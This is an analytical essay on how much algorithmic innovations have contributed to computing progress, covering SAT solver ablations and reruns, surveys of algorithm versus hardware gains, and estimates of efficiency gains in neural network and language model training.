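An ablation removes one component of a system to measure what it contributed. Lynce and Marques-Silva's *Building State-of-the-Art SAT Solvers* was an early attempt to find out what made the new solvers effective. Katebi and colleagues ran a much larger test on MiniSat, a popular solver that combines clause learning with watched literals, VSIDS and restarts. They collected 1,000 problems from 12 application areas and made ten versions of each by shuffling its variables and clauses. Each run had a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

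| Change to MiniSat | Runs solved (of 10,000) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,068 | – |
| No clause learning | 4,837 | 47% |
| DLIS instead of VSIDS | 6,932 | 24% |
| Counters instead of watched literals | 8,409 | 7% |
| No restarts | 8,653 | 5% |

Clause learning was clearly the most valuable component, but how much worse MiniSat performed without it depended on the mix of problems. On circuit testing, MiniSat without learning solved 965 of 1,000 runs, compared with all 1,000 for the full program. On network configuration, it solved none of 100, while the full program solved 87.

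Counting solved problems also makes gains in speed look small. In the competition data that Grace studied, solving times were spread fairly evenly over about six orders of magnitude, so a solver that becomes ten times faster gains only about a sixth of the problems. Watched literals may therefore have sped up MiniSat much more than a 7% loss suggests.

Unexpectedly, MiniSat solved more runs when it chose variables completely at random (7,325) than when it used DLIS. Part of the 24% loss therefore comes from DLIS being a poor substitute that takes a lot of computation, and a different substitute would have made VSIDS look less important.

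The ablation also couldn't remove learning completely. VSIDS gets its scores from conflicts, so the version without learning still had to analyze every conflict and update the scores before discarding the clause. It still did much of the work of learning and got some of the benefit through the updated scores.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers of different generations in a uniform style, without optimizing them for particular hardware. As another comparison, Fichte and colleagues ran these solvers on the same 200 problems and two computers as in their main test.

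| Knuth's solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| DPLL | 6 | 4 |
| DPLL with preprocessing | 4 | 45 |
| Clause learning | 31 | 98 |
| Clause learning with preprocessing | 31 | 104 |

On the newer computer, preprocessing multiplied DPLL's total by 11 but added only 6% to the total for clause learning. On the older computer, it helped neither. An ablation of a modern solver would therefore show little benefit from preprocessing, although it could have been very valuable to someone with a fast computer and no clause learning. *Life span of SAT techniques* (2024) addresses this problem by switching four features of CaDiCaL both on and off, one at a time, partly to test whether features can substitute for one another.

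### Why old timings and competitions disagree

Marques-Silva compared solvers from different years on nine problems, and Grace reproduces the times. The table shows five of them, in seconds. POSIT uses plain backtracking and the others use clause learning.

| Problem | POSIT (1994) | GRASP (1996) | Chaff (2003) | MiniSat (2003) | PicoSAT (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 311 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
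| design_1 | over 1,800 | 34.6 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 17.5 | 111 | 45 |
| w08_15 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 99 | 72 |
| c6288 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |

It is unclear whether each solver ran on a computer from its own period, but better hardware could not explain a 15,000-fold speedup between 1994 and 1996. The solver responsible for the gain also differs by problem. GRASP accounts for the whole gain on the first problem. On the second, GRASP was at least 52 times faster than POSIT, and Chaff was 99 times faster than GRASP. On the third, only Chaff's gain is visible.

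Grace found much slower progress in the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Her summary gives an improvement of 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem, but her detailed figures are somewhat higher. For 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, the fastest solver's time fell by an average of 19% a year. The average was 13% for the first two years and 36% for the next two, though the organizers also changed computers in 2011. For randomly generated problems, the fastest time fell by an average of 12% or 29% a year, depending on whether she used easier or harder problems of each type.

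Results for individual problems varied widely around these averages. Over two years, the ratio of new time to old time was spread almost evenly between zero and one. About 6% of the problems changed by less than 1%, and a few took two to ten times longer. Problems that initially took over 100 seconds improved by 24% a year, compared with 9% for those that took under a second.

Several differences explain why Marques-Silva's timings show faster progress:

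- He chose problems to illustrate how far solvers had come, while the competition problems were a broader sample.
- His timings begin before GRASP, and Grace's data begin six years after Chaff.
- Grace's averages leave out problems that no solver finished in one of the two years. A problem that went from impossible to easy, like 4pipe_4_ooo, would not count at all.
- Competition organizers may drop problems that have become too easy, which removes some of the biggest successes from later comparisons.

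The measured speedup also depends on the averaging method. Suppose one problem in ten becomes 1,000 times faster and the other nine don't change. Grace's measure, the average ratio of new time to old time, falls from 1 to 0.90, an improvement of 10%. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal factors, shows a twofold speedup. Neither number is enough to tell that the entire gain came from one problem. If a different problem makes such a leap in each competition, the average will improve smoothly even though no single problem did.

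### Thirty years of solvers on one computer

Sakallah and Marques-Silva have both said that SAT solving has had no major performance breakthrough in almost two decades. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) set out to refute this. Biere, Fleury and colleagues collected past competition winners and other historic solvers, repaired the code to run on current systems, and gave each solver up to 5,000 seconds per problem on identical computers. The table shows how many problems selected solvers solved in four competition sets, using the later, extended results from *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023).

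| Solver | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSIT (1995) | 7 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| GRASP (1997) | 3 | 35 | 7 | 15 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 47 | 87 |
| MiniSat (2005) | 61 | 153 | 135 | 110 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 190 | 141 |
| Glucose (2011) | 75 | 212 | 191 | 165 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 74 | 217 | 237 | 181 |
| Kissat (2020) | 80 | 242 | 276 | 220 |
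| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 79 | 235 | 272 | 285 |

Solvers have continued to improve. On the 2022 set, Kissat solved almost six times as many problems as Chaff. Biere and colleagues describe the progress as mostly slow from year to year, with a jump every three to five years. They use "jump" more loosely than AI Impacts does, and their first example, a jump around 2006 that they attribute to preprocessing, is less clear than it sounds. Preprocessing reached the top of the competition in 2005 with SatELite-GTI, a preprocessor attached to MiniSat. But across their seven problem sets, SatELite-GTI beat the 2005 version of MiniSat on four, tied on one and lost on two, and it never led by more than 13 problems.

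Chaff's lead over the earlier trend depends on the problem set used to measure it. On the 2022 set, the best solver from 1992 finished 14 problems and the best from 1995 finished 24, a gain of 3.3 a year. Six years later, Chaff finished 23 more, which is about seven years of progress at that rate, so it was only one year ahead of the trend. On the 2011 set, the same calculation puts it about 17 years ahead, a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. These figures are very rough because the trends rest on only two or three early solvers.

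Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they have a stake in the result, since all of them enter or organize the competitions. They also warn that programmers tune new solvers on past competition problems. The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, beat Kissat by 65 problems on the 2023 set but lost to it narrowly on the 2022 set. Biere and colleagues wonder whether the entrants, who submit some of the problems, had favored ones that suited their new techniques. Differences within a single year are usually tiny. In the official 2023 SAT Competition results, the top three solvers on satisfiable problems solved 123, 122 and 122 of them.

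Progress in competitions doesn't always carry over to other uses. Biere and colleagues cite a study in which the winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better than MiniSat on most families of a related optimization problem.

In the Time Leap Challenge of Fichte and colleagues, the best new solver on the old computer did somewhat better than the best old solver on the new one. But when they counted a problem as solved if any of the three solvers in a group finished it, both groups solved 124 problems. All six solvers use clause learning, so this test measures the engineering that followed GRASP but not the original breakthrough.

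Its results for GRASP also differ from those of the reruns. On the 1999 computer, GRASP finished 73 problems and zChaff, a version of Chaff, only 48. GRASP finished just 76 on the 2019 computer, while the other old solvers improved far more. Wrong answers may explain the difference from the reruns, because Fichte and colleagues did not check the solvers' output, whereas Biere and colleagues had to fix bugs that made several old solvers give incorrect results. The choice of problems may also have contributed.

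### How far the credit can be divided

Comparing solvers in the order they appeared gives clause learning little credit on recent problems. POSIT, which does not learn clauses, beat GRASP, which does, on six of the seven sets that Biere and colleagues tested. Chaff, which kept GRASP's type of conflict analysis, then beat both on nearly every set. In the ablation of MiniSat, however, learning ranked first, contributing about twice as much as the next component.

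The results conflict because each method measures learning alongside a different set of other improvements. Suppose that learning reduces the number of steps a hundredfold, but makes each step 50 times slower with counters and only twice as slow with watched literals, and that watched literals give no speedup without learned clauses. If learning is added first, it gives a 2× speedup, and watched literals then give a further 25×. If watched literals are added first, they give no speedup, and learning then gives the full 50×. The log share of learning is 18% in the first case and 100% in the second. Log shares are independent of order only when each improvement gives the same speedup factor whatever else is in the program, and SAT solvers are far from meeting that condition.

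VSIDS had to come after clause learning, because its scores depend on conflicts that the solver has already analyzed. It is more reasonable to treat GRASP's learning and Chaff's engineering as a single advance that took five years, and to compare it with the tuning that followed. Results from Knuth's solvers suggest that this advance is still indispensable, since DPLL with preprocessing finished fewer than half as many problems as clause learning on the 2019 computer. But Chaff could not finish most of the problems in the 2022 set that solvers can now finish thanks to two decades of tuning.

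## Surveys of many algorithms at once, 2010 to 2021

Algorithms for the Fourier transform, linear programming, factoring and satisfiability are well documented partly because they improved so much, so they may be unrepresentative of algorithms in general. Between 2010 and 2021, several researchers studied algorithms for many problems at once, but their results conflict.

### The claim that algorithms beat hardware

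In December 2010, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms "have vastly exceeded even the dramatic performance gains due to increased processor speed". Its main evidence was Grötschel's production-planning model, which better software had sped up far more than faster processors had. It also cited Grötschel's figure of a roughly 30,000× gain in mixed-integer programming.

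The council conceded that progress in speech recognition, translation and chess was hard to quantify, because these programs had improved in quality as well as speed. Edward Lazowska, a computer scientist who co-chaired the group behind the report, made a similar concession in remarks in the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), but he thought that recent advances in language understanding and computer vision also supported the report's conclusion.

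Sherry and Thompson objected that the council had generalized from linear solvers alone, when other algorithms might not have done as well. The mixed-integer figure does little to answer this objection, because mixed-integer solvers solve a linear program at every branch of their search.

### Six domains

Grace's 2013 study was broader, covering satisfiability, board games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She wanted to know how much of an algorithm's improvement comes immediately from large insights and how much from later tinkering, because she thought the answer would help predict how quickly AI software might improve itself. She used whatever data she could find, including competition results, rating lists for chess and Go programs, factoring records, and companies' tests of successive versions of their software.

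Grace notes that people tend to write about algorithms that improved unusually fast or slowly, and that a report arguing for more scientific computing may pick the most impressive cases. She therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective surveys, and problems singled out early more than problems chosen after the progress had happened. Competitions are also biased, because programmers work hardest on whatever the organizers measure. For example, it is easier to score how well a program recognizes speech in particular conditions than how wide a range of conditions it can handle. Overall, she expects her figures to overstate the kind of progress people care about.

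She found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. On a log scale, algorithms therefore account for between a third and a half of the combined improvement.

Her conclusion that progress was mostly incremental and smooth depends partly on when her data begin. Her satisfiability competitions start after Chaff, and her figures for commercial solvers start after Karmarkar's paper, so her data miss the best-known breakthroughs in both fields. Factoring is better evidence for her conclusion, because record setters switched to the number field sieve during the period she covered and the rate of progress hardly changed.

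### Hanson's puzzle

The economist Robin Hanson had seen some of Grace's results before she published them, and wrote about them on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, so a dollar bought about 41% more computing each year. Hardly anything else improves that fast, yet algorithms seemed to improve at a rate within a factor of two of hardware's. Hanson found this odd because chips and algorithms are developed so differently. Huge companies develop chips through closely coordinated research, while algorithms come mostly from many small groups that watch and copy one another.

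In three of the examples he quotes, algorithms account for about 60% of the combined gain on a log scale: 61% for the production-planning model, 60% for sparse linear systems (large sets of equations in which most coefficients are zero), and 59% for simulations of many bodies that attract one another.

Hanson considered four explanations. Digital technologies might improve quickly because engineers can reason about them formally, but he doubted this, since many digital technologies improve slowly. Better programming tools might speed up both fields, though people in neither field give them much of the credit. Progress in algorithms might drive progress in hardware, but that wasn't the story he had heard. He found it most plausible that hardware drives algorithms, because there are always plenty of decent ideas but people can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. He later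 added that people might also know of better algorithms already, but have to wait for machines large enough to make their overhead worthwhile. Such algorithms would be latent ideas, like the FFT before 1965.

Individual processors had stopped getting faster at the old rate, while the number of processors in a machine kept growing. This change offers a test of whether improvements in hardware drive improvements in algorithms. Hanson predicted that if they do, serial algorithms (which do one step at a time) should improve more slowly, and parallel algorithms should improve as fast as before.

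The later survey by Li and colleagues is evidence against this prediction. Progress on exact serial algorithms peaked in the 1970s, about three decades before improvements in the speed of individual processors slowed. Progress on parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s, although parallel hardware kept improving long afterward. However, these peaks are in theoretical improvements, which a mathematician can find without a fast computer.

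Hanson's explanation is more plausible for tuning, which takes many test runs. The linear programming data fit the explanation fairly well. From 1988 to 2004, Bixby measured gains of about 66% a year from algorithms and 59% from machines. From 2001 to 2020, Koch and colleagues measured about 12% a year from algorithms and 16% from machines. The two rates fell together, but two overlapping periods with different test problems are weak evidence of a cause.

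Another favorite example of algorithmic progress is Poisson's equation, which physicists use to calculate quantities such as the electric potential around a set of charges. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) plots the gains from algorithms for solving it against the density of transistors on a chip. Both grew by a factor of about 16 million, or 24 doublings, over a similar period. Some of this coincidence may come from the choice of problem size.

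The match holds only for a grid with 64 points per side. With n points per side, the work fell from about n⁷ steps to about n³, a speedup of n⁴, and 64⁴ happens to equal 2²⁴. The speedup from algorithms would have been about a million× on a grid with 32 points per side, well behind hardware, and 268 million× with 128 points.

This series has also run out of room for improvement, because a three-dimensional grid has n³ points and no method can calculate them all in fewer than n³ steps. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (2023) argues more generally that little improvement is possible in scientific computing once someone has found a linear-time algorithm.

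### Jumps in 38 trends

Grace and others at AI Impacts then looked for jumps across technology as a whole, and by 2020 they had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. Twelve of the trends contained at least one jump that was large (equal to a century or more of earlier progress) and robust. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, or 16% on a log scale.

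AI Impacts treats its figures as rough upper bounds for technology in general, because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and had offered a bounty for suggestions. But the 16% is not an upper bound on the contribution of all jumps, because it leaves out jumps of less than a century and those that broke from an unclear trend, which together make up 74 of the 88 found. The researchers also followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed other jumps.

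The sample has little to do with algorithms. Only two of the trends concern AI: the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in image recognition. Neither had a jump of ten years or more, even when the neural network AlexNet improved image recognition. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that product features such as the size of ships averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Jumps were rarer in measures closer to a product's main purpose. Running time is usually such a measure, so 16% may be too high for algorithms even if it is right for the trends in the sample.

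The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, one of the ten events behind the large, robust jumps, shows how incremental progress can produce a jump. Airplanes got faster gradually after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners, and the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped by more than 300 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first airplane had had enough range to make the crossing in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend.

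The airplanes had to pass a threshold in range before their speed counted. An algorithm that enters use at its crossover size, by contrast, is at first no faster than the old one. A large jump is more likely when something other than input size delays a method's use, as obscurity did with the FFT.

Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those a change came at the same time as a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that someone should check. Factoring would be an exception, since the record began to grow faster with almost no jump.

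### 113 families of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson answered the council's claim with a survey of problems drawn from textbooks. They started from the syllabi of 20 leading computer science departments, identified 11 subfields, and took one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s where one existed. In the resulting 57 books they found 113 families, whose history they traced through more than 1,137 research papers. This method guards against picking successes much better than Grace's or PCAST's did, though textbook writers may still prefer problems with an interesting history.

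An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered its family's worst-case asymptotic complexity. The average family had about eight algorithms, but only 1.44 of them improved on the first. Roughly 70% of all the algorithms were neither the first in their family nor an improvement.

The maximum subarray problem, which has uses in genetics, illustrates the method. It asks for the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, 1, the best run is 4, −1, 2, which adds up to 5. Brute force adds up every possible run separately. The best algorithm, by Kadane, goes through the list once and computes, at each number, the largest sum of any run ending there. This is the larger of the number alone and the number plus the previous sum. The sums here are 3, −2, 4, 3, 5, −1 and 1, and the largest, 5, is the answer.

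| Date | Method | Steps grow as | Gain over previous method at n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Brute force | n³ | – |
| By 1979 | Grenander | n² | 1 million× |
| By 1979 | Shamos | n log n | 50,000× |
| 1982 | Kadane | n | 20× |

The total gain is a trillionfold in five years. No further improvement is possible by this measure, because any method has to read the whole list. Spread over the 42 years to 2019, the gain averages about 93% a year, but this average doesn't show that all of it came in the first five years.

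Sherry and Thompson took this way of scoring steps from a 2020 article in *Science* by Leiserson and colleagues, who had used it for the maximum-flow problem. The height of each step is the number of problems the new algorithm could solve in the time the first algorithm took to solve one. Progress on maximum flow also came in large, infrequent steps.

Nearly half of the 113 families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, generally because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. For example, the obvious way to build the fastest possible search tree for a list of items takes exponential time. In 1971, Knuth reduced this to n³, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to n log n.

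For families between these extremes, the result depends heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft, Sherry and Thompson estimate that hardware improved 50,000× from 1978 to 2017, or about 32% a year. The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only when problems reach about a trillion items. PCAST's statement about "many areas" therefore holds for large problems but is wrong for the typical algorithm at the sizes most people use. The draft had 128 families, compared with 113 in the later version, and 13% in the fastest group rather than 14%, but the three medians were the same. The findings don't seem to depend much on exactly which problems are included.

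Progress was fastest in the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known. It later slowed partly because many algorithms can't get any better by this measure. Li and colleagues say around half of problems have an asymptotically optimal algorithm, while *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* gives 64%, although both cite the same research on lower bounds.

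Researchers may also have moved to approximate algorithms, which Sherry and Thompson leave out. All known exact methods for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of stops, take exponential time. Sherry and Thompson count no effective improvement when an algorithm family moves from one exponential method to another. Li and colleagues report that an approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and find a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. Neural networks also give approximate answers, so a survey of exact algorithms leaves out most of what people now call AI.

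### Why the surveys disagree

Sherry and Thompson's finding that improvements are large but infrequent is partly a result of their counting rule. They count only reductions in growth rate, so the graph for each family is flat between such discoveries. The rule excludes Leiserson's 53,000-fold speedup of matrix multiplication and the 43,500-fold speedup of the simplex method that PCAST cited. But it would count Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, which almost nobody used as a solver, as one of the largest improvements ever.

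Benchmarks have the opposite effect, because they mix breakthroughs with tuning and often with faster hardware. Suppose that computers get 40% faster every year and that tuning makes a program 20% faster every year. Halfway through a 20-year period, a breakthrough makes the program ten times faster. Three researchers could describe the same history as follows:

| What the researcher measures | Breakthrough's log share | Size of the jump |
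|---|---|---|
| Speed on each year's new computers | 18% | 4.4 years |
| Speed on one computer | 39% | 12.6 years |
| Asymptotic complexity | 100% | No earlier trend to compare with |

The three researchers reach different conclusions, though none has made a mistake. The first sees a fairly smooth curve with a small bump, like many of Grace's. The second finds a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard. The third finds a single step and no other progress.

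Differences in problem size widen the disagreement. Sherry and Thompson credit a new algorithm with its full advantage at a million items in the year it is published, even if nobody could handle that many at the time. Benchmarks and records use problems that people can solve, so the advantage often grows as problems get larger, as it did for the number field sieve. Averaging over many problems smooths the curve further.

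### Improvements that stay on paper

Users don't always notice an improvement in asymptotic complexity, so such improvements are an unreliable guide to practice. Fast matrix multiplication is the best-known example. Judging by growth rates alone, the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method would multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices about 20 times faster than Strassen's, but its constants make it impractical. Three decades of further work lowered the exponent from 2.3755 to about 2.3716, which would save only about 3% at that size even if the constants were no worse.

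Maximum flow has had more dramatic improvements in theory. Quanta Magazine (2022) explains the problem as sending as many trucks as possible from Los Angeles to New York over roads of limited capacity. The classic method finds a route with spare room, sends as many trucks as will fit, and repeats until no route has room. If two trucks use a five-lane highway and a two-lane bridge, the highway has room for three more and the bridge for none. The method also records that it could send two trucks back, which lets it undo a bad choice later.

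In 2010, researchers found a method that considers the whole network at once. According to MIT News, its running time grows as (N + L)^(4/3), where N is the number of junctions and L the number of links, compared with (N + L)^(3/2) for the fastest earlier algorithm. In 2022, another team brought the exponent almost down to 1. When N + L is a billion, these formulas make the 2010 method about 32 times faster than the earlier algorithm, and the 2022 method about 1,000 times faster than the 2010 one.

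The 2010 team announced its result without having written a program. The 2022 algorithm improves the flow around one loop of the network at a time and uses a complicated data structure to find good loops quickly. It also needs to be simplified before it can be useful in practice. John Hopcroft, a computer scientist at Cornell, told MIT News that he was more impressed by the 2010 algorithm's technique, which he expected to work on many other problems, than by its immediate practicality. A theoretical step can therefore be valuable without making any program faster, but a graph of running times won't show that value.

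A 2025 result on shortest paths is harder still to notice in practice. In its best classical form, Dijkstra's algorithm takes about L + N log N steps to find the shortest routes from one point to all others in a network of N points and L links. Ran Duan of Tsinghua University and colleagues reduced this to L(log N)^(2/3), the first such improvement in decades for general directed networks. With a million points and about as many links, the formulas give a speedup of less than 3×. With five links per point, the new formula gives more steps than the old one until the network has about 10³³ points. Constant factors would change these figures, but the new method is complicated and unlikely to have smaller constants than Dijkstra's.

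These three problems are probably worse than average in this respect. Theorists have studied them for decades, so the easy improvements were found long ago and the remaining ones require elaborate methods. Many improvements of the 1970s and early 1980s were much simpler. Kadane's algorithm takes only a few lines of code, and it is faster than brute force on all but the shortest lists. Sherry and Thompson ran no programs, however, so their survey doesn't show in how many of the 113 families people use the algorithm that is best in theory.

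## Training neural networks: what each innovation was worth

A survey like Sherry and Thompson's can't cover neural networks, because the only way to find out how much work a network needs to learn a task is to train it. Researchers measure that work by counting the additions and multiplications in the training run, which they call training compute.

If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is f. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats f as a function of C, since a method might reduce compute by a factor of 5 in a small training run and 500 in a large one. Most earlier studies assumed the same gain at every scale and found smooth progress.

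### Two smooth curves

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an annual image-recognition contest and set off the current wave of interest in the field. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump over the earlier trend, but this is weak evidence that progress was smooth. The trend was based on only the contest's two previous years, and because the contest was held yearly, AlexNet would have needed more than eleven years' worth of progress at once to count as a ten-year jump.

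Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Because AlexNet was the baseline, their study can't show how much AlexNet itself improved efficiency. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved 11-fold in the same seven years. The table shows the networks that held the efficiency record. The steps and log shares are calculated from Hernandez and Brown's totals.

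| Network | Total saving | Step | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 4.3× | 39% |
| MobileNet | 11× | 2.6× | 25% |
| ShuffleNet | 21× | 1.9× | 17% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 1.2× | 5% |
| EfficientNet | 44× | 1.8× | 15% |

No step dominates, and each network combined several ideas. The figures also depend on details of training. AlexNet went through its images 90 times, but 62 passes were almost enough, and counting only those would reduce the total from 44× to 30×. Hernandez and Brown also used a smoother learning-rate schedule (the plan for how much to adjust the network at each stage) for the later networks but not for AlexNet. This often improved measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, as much as most steps in the table.

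The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted them to a standard formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

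Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the number of tokens it trained on, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues represented better methods by letting each parameter and each token count for more every year, by a fixed percentage, and looked for the percentages that fitted best. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

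Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this work implies a total algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. The compute developers used grew about ten-million-fold over the same period, so algorithms account for 38% of the combined growth on a log scale.

The formula assumes a constant rate of progress, so the fit could not have shown a jump. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which α and β changed over time, which would make the gain depend on scale, and some of these fitted almost as well. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho later conceded that the formula also wrongly assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting bias could mean the true growth rate is as much as nine times slower.

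### Swapping old parts into a new model

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000× gain to particular inventions. The period includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM ("long short-term memory") reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. The Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on any earlier one and can process a whole passage at once during training.

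Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older or alternative version. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Newer component | Purpose | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main step, not after | Keeps numbers in a manageable range | 1.87× |
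| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Indicates the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms signals within a layer | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | Simplifies the normalization | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four groups of changes made since 2017 gives 3.55×, but a "retro" Transformer with all four reversed was only 1.33 times less efficient. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. An old component performs badly among new ones not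 designed to work with it, so removing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. Katebi's ablation of MiniSat may have the same weakness.

The size of the overlap is uncertain. Comparing individual training runs instead of curves fitted to many runs gives 2.7× and 5.9× for the two combined gains.

Some innovations are hard to test in small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these come to about 76×, roughly 1/290 of 22,000×.

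### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

The next experiments looked for the missing factor in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20 or 30 million, and tuned the learning rate for each type. They then subtracted 1.9 from each loss, because no model can predict language perfectly and about that much loss would always remain. For the best models at each amount of compute C, the avoidable loss followed these curves:

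- LSTM: 39.7/C^0.067
- Modern Transformer: 86.2/C^0.093

Ten times as much compute reduces the Transformer's avoidable loss by 19% and the LSTM's by only 14%, because their scaling exponents are 0.093 and 0.067. To match the improvement a Transformer gets from a tenfold increase, an LSTM needs an increase of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24-fold. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute. It was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4, and extrapolating the curves to the largest training runs of 2017 gives about 77×.

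The two curves cross at roughly 10¹³ operations, a tiny amount of computing even in 2017. This estimate is rough because the crossover is well below the range of the experiments. It suggests that training runs were already far beyond the crossover when the Transformer was introduced, so much of its advantage was available at once. In factoring, by contrast, record setters adopted the number field sieve close to its crossover size and saw little immediate gain.

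Whether the Transformer's 77× gain over LSTMs counts as a jump depends on how fast models were improving before it, which nobody has measured well. At the average rate implied by a 22,000× gain over 11 years, 77× equals almost five years of progress, but that average includes the Transformer's own gain. If LSTMs had been improving by only 20% a year, 77× would equal about 24 years of progress.

The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes between them as independent of scale. But even this small difference would add a factor of almost 2 if it persisted up to the training runs of 2023.

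### The correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla

The second scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase. Their rule is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

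Later researchers traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's models, the parameters that his team left out of its count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for what the correction saves. It gives the following results:

| Training compute (operations) | Saving from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10²² (their figure for 2023) | 3.7× |
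| 10²⁴ | 18× |

The mistake made almost no difference in smaller runs. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that it lasted two years partly for this reason and partly because the large training runs needed to expose it were expensive. The saving from correcting it is also hypothetical for many models, since nobody knows how closely their developers followed Kaplan's advice.

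Chinchilla scaling changed how developers choose model size and the amount of training data, but not the training method. It is incremental tuning by any ordinary standard, although its value grows with scale, as a breakthrough's does.

### How 3,360× divides

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results and extended them to the compute of a notable model in 2023. The logarithms and shares below are calculated from their factors.

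| Source of the gain | Factor | Natural logarithm | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything that doesn't depend on scale | 2.6× | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 8.12 | 100% |

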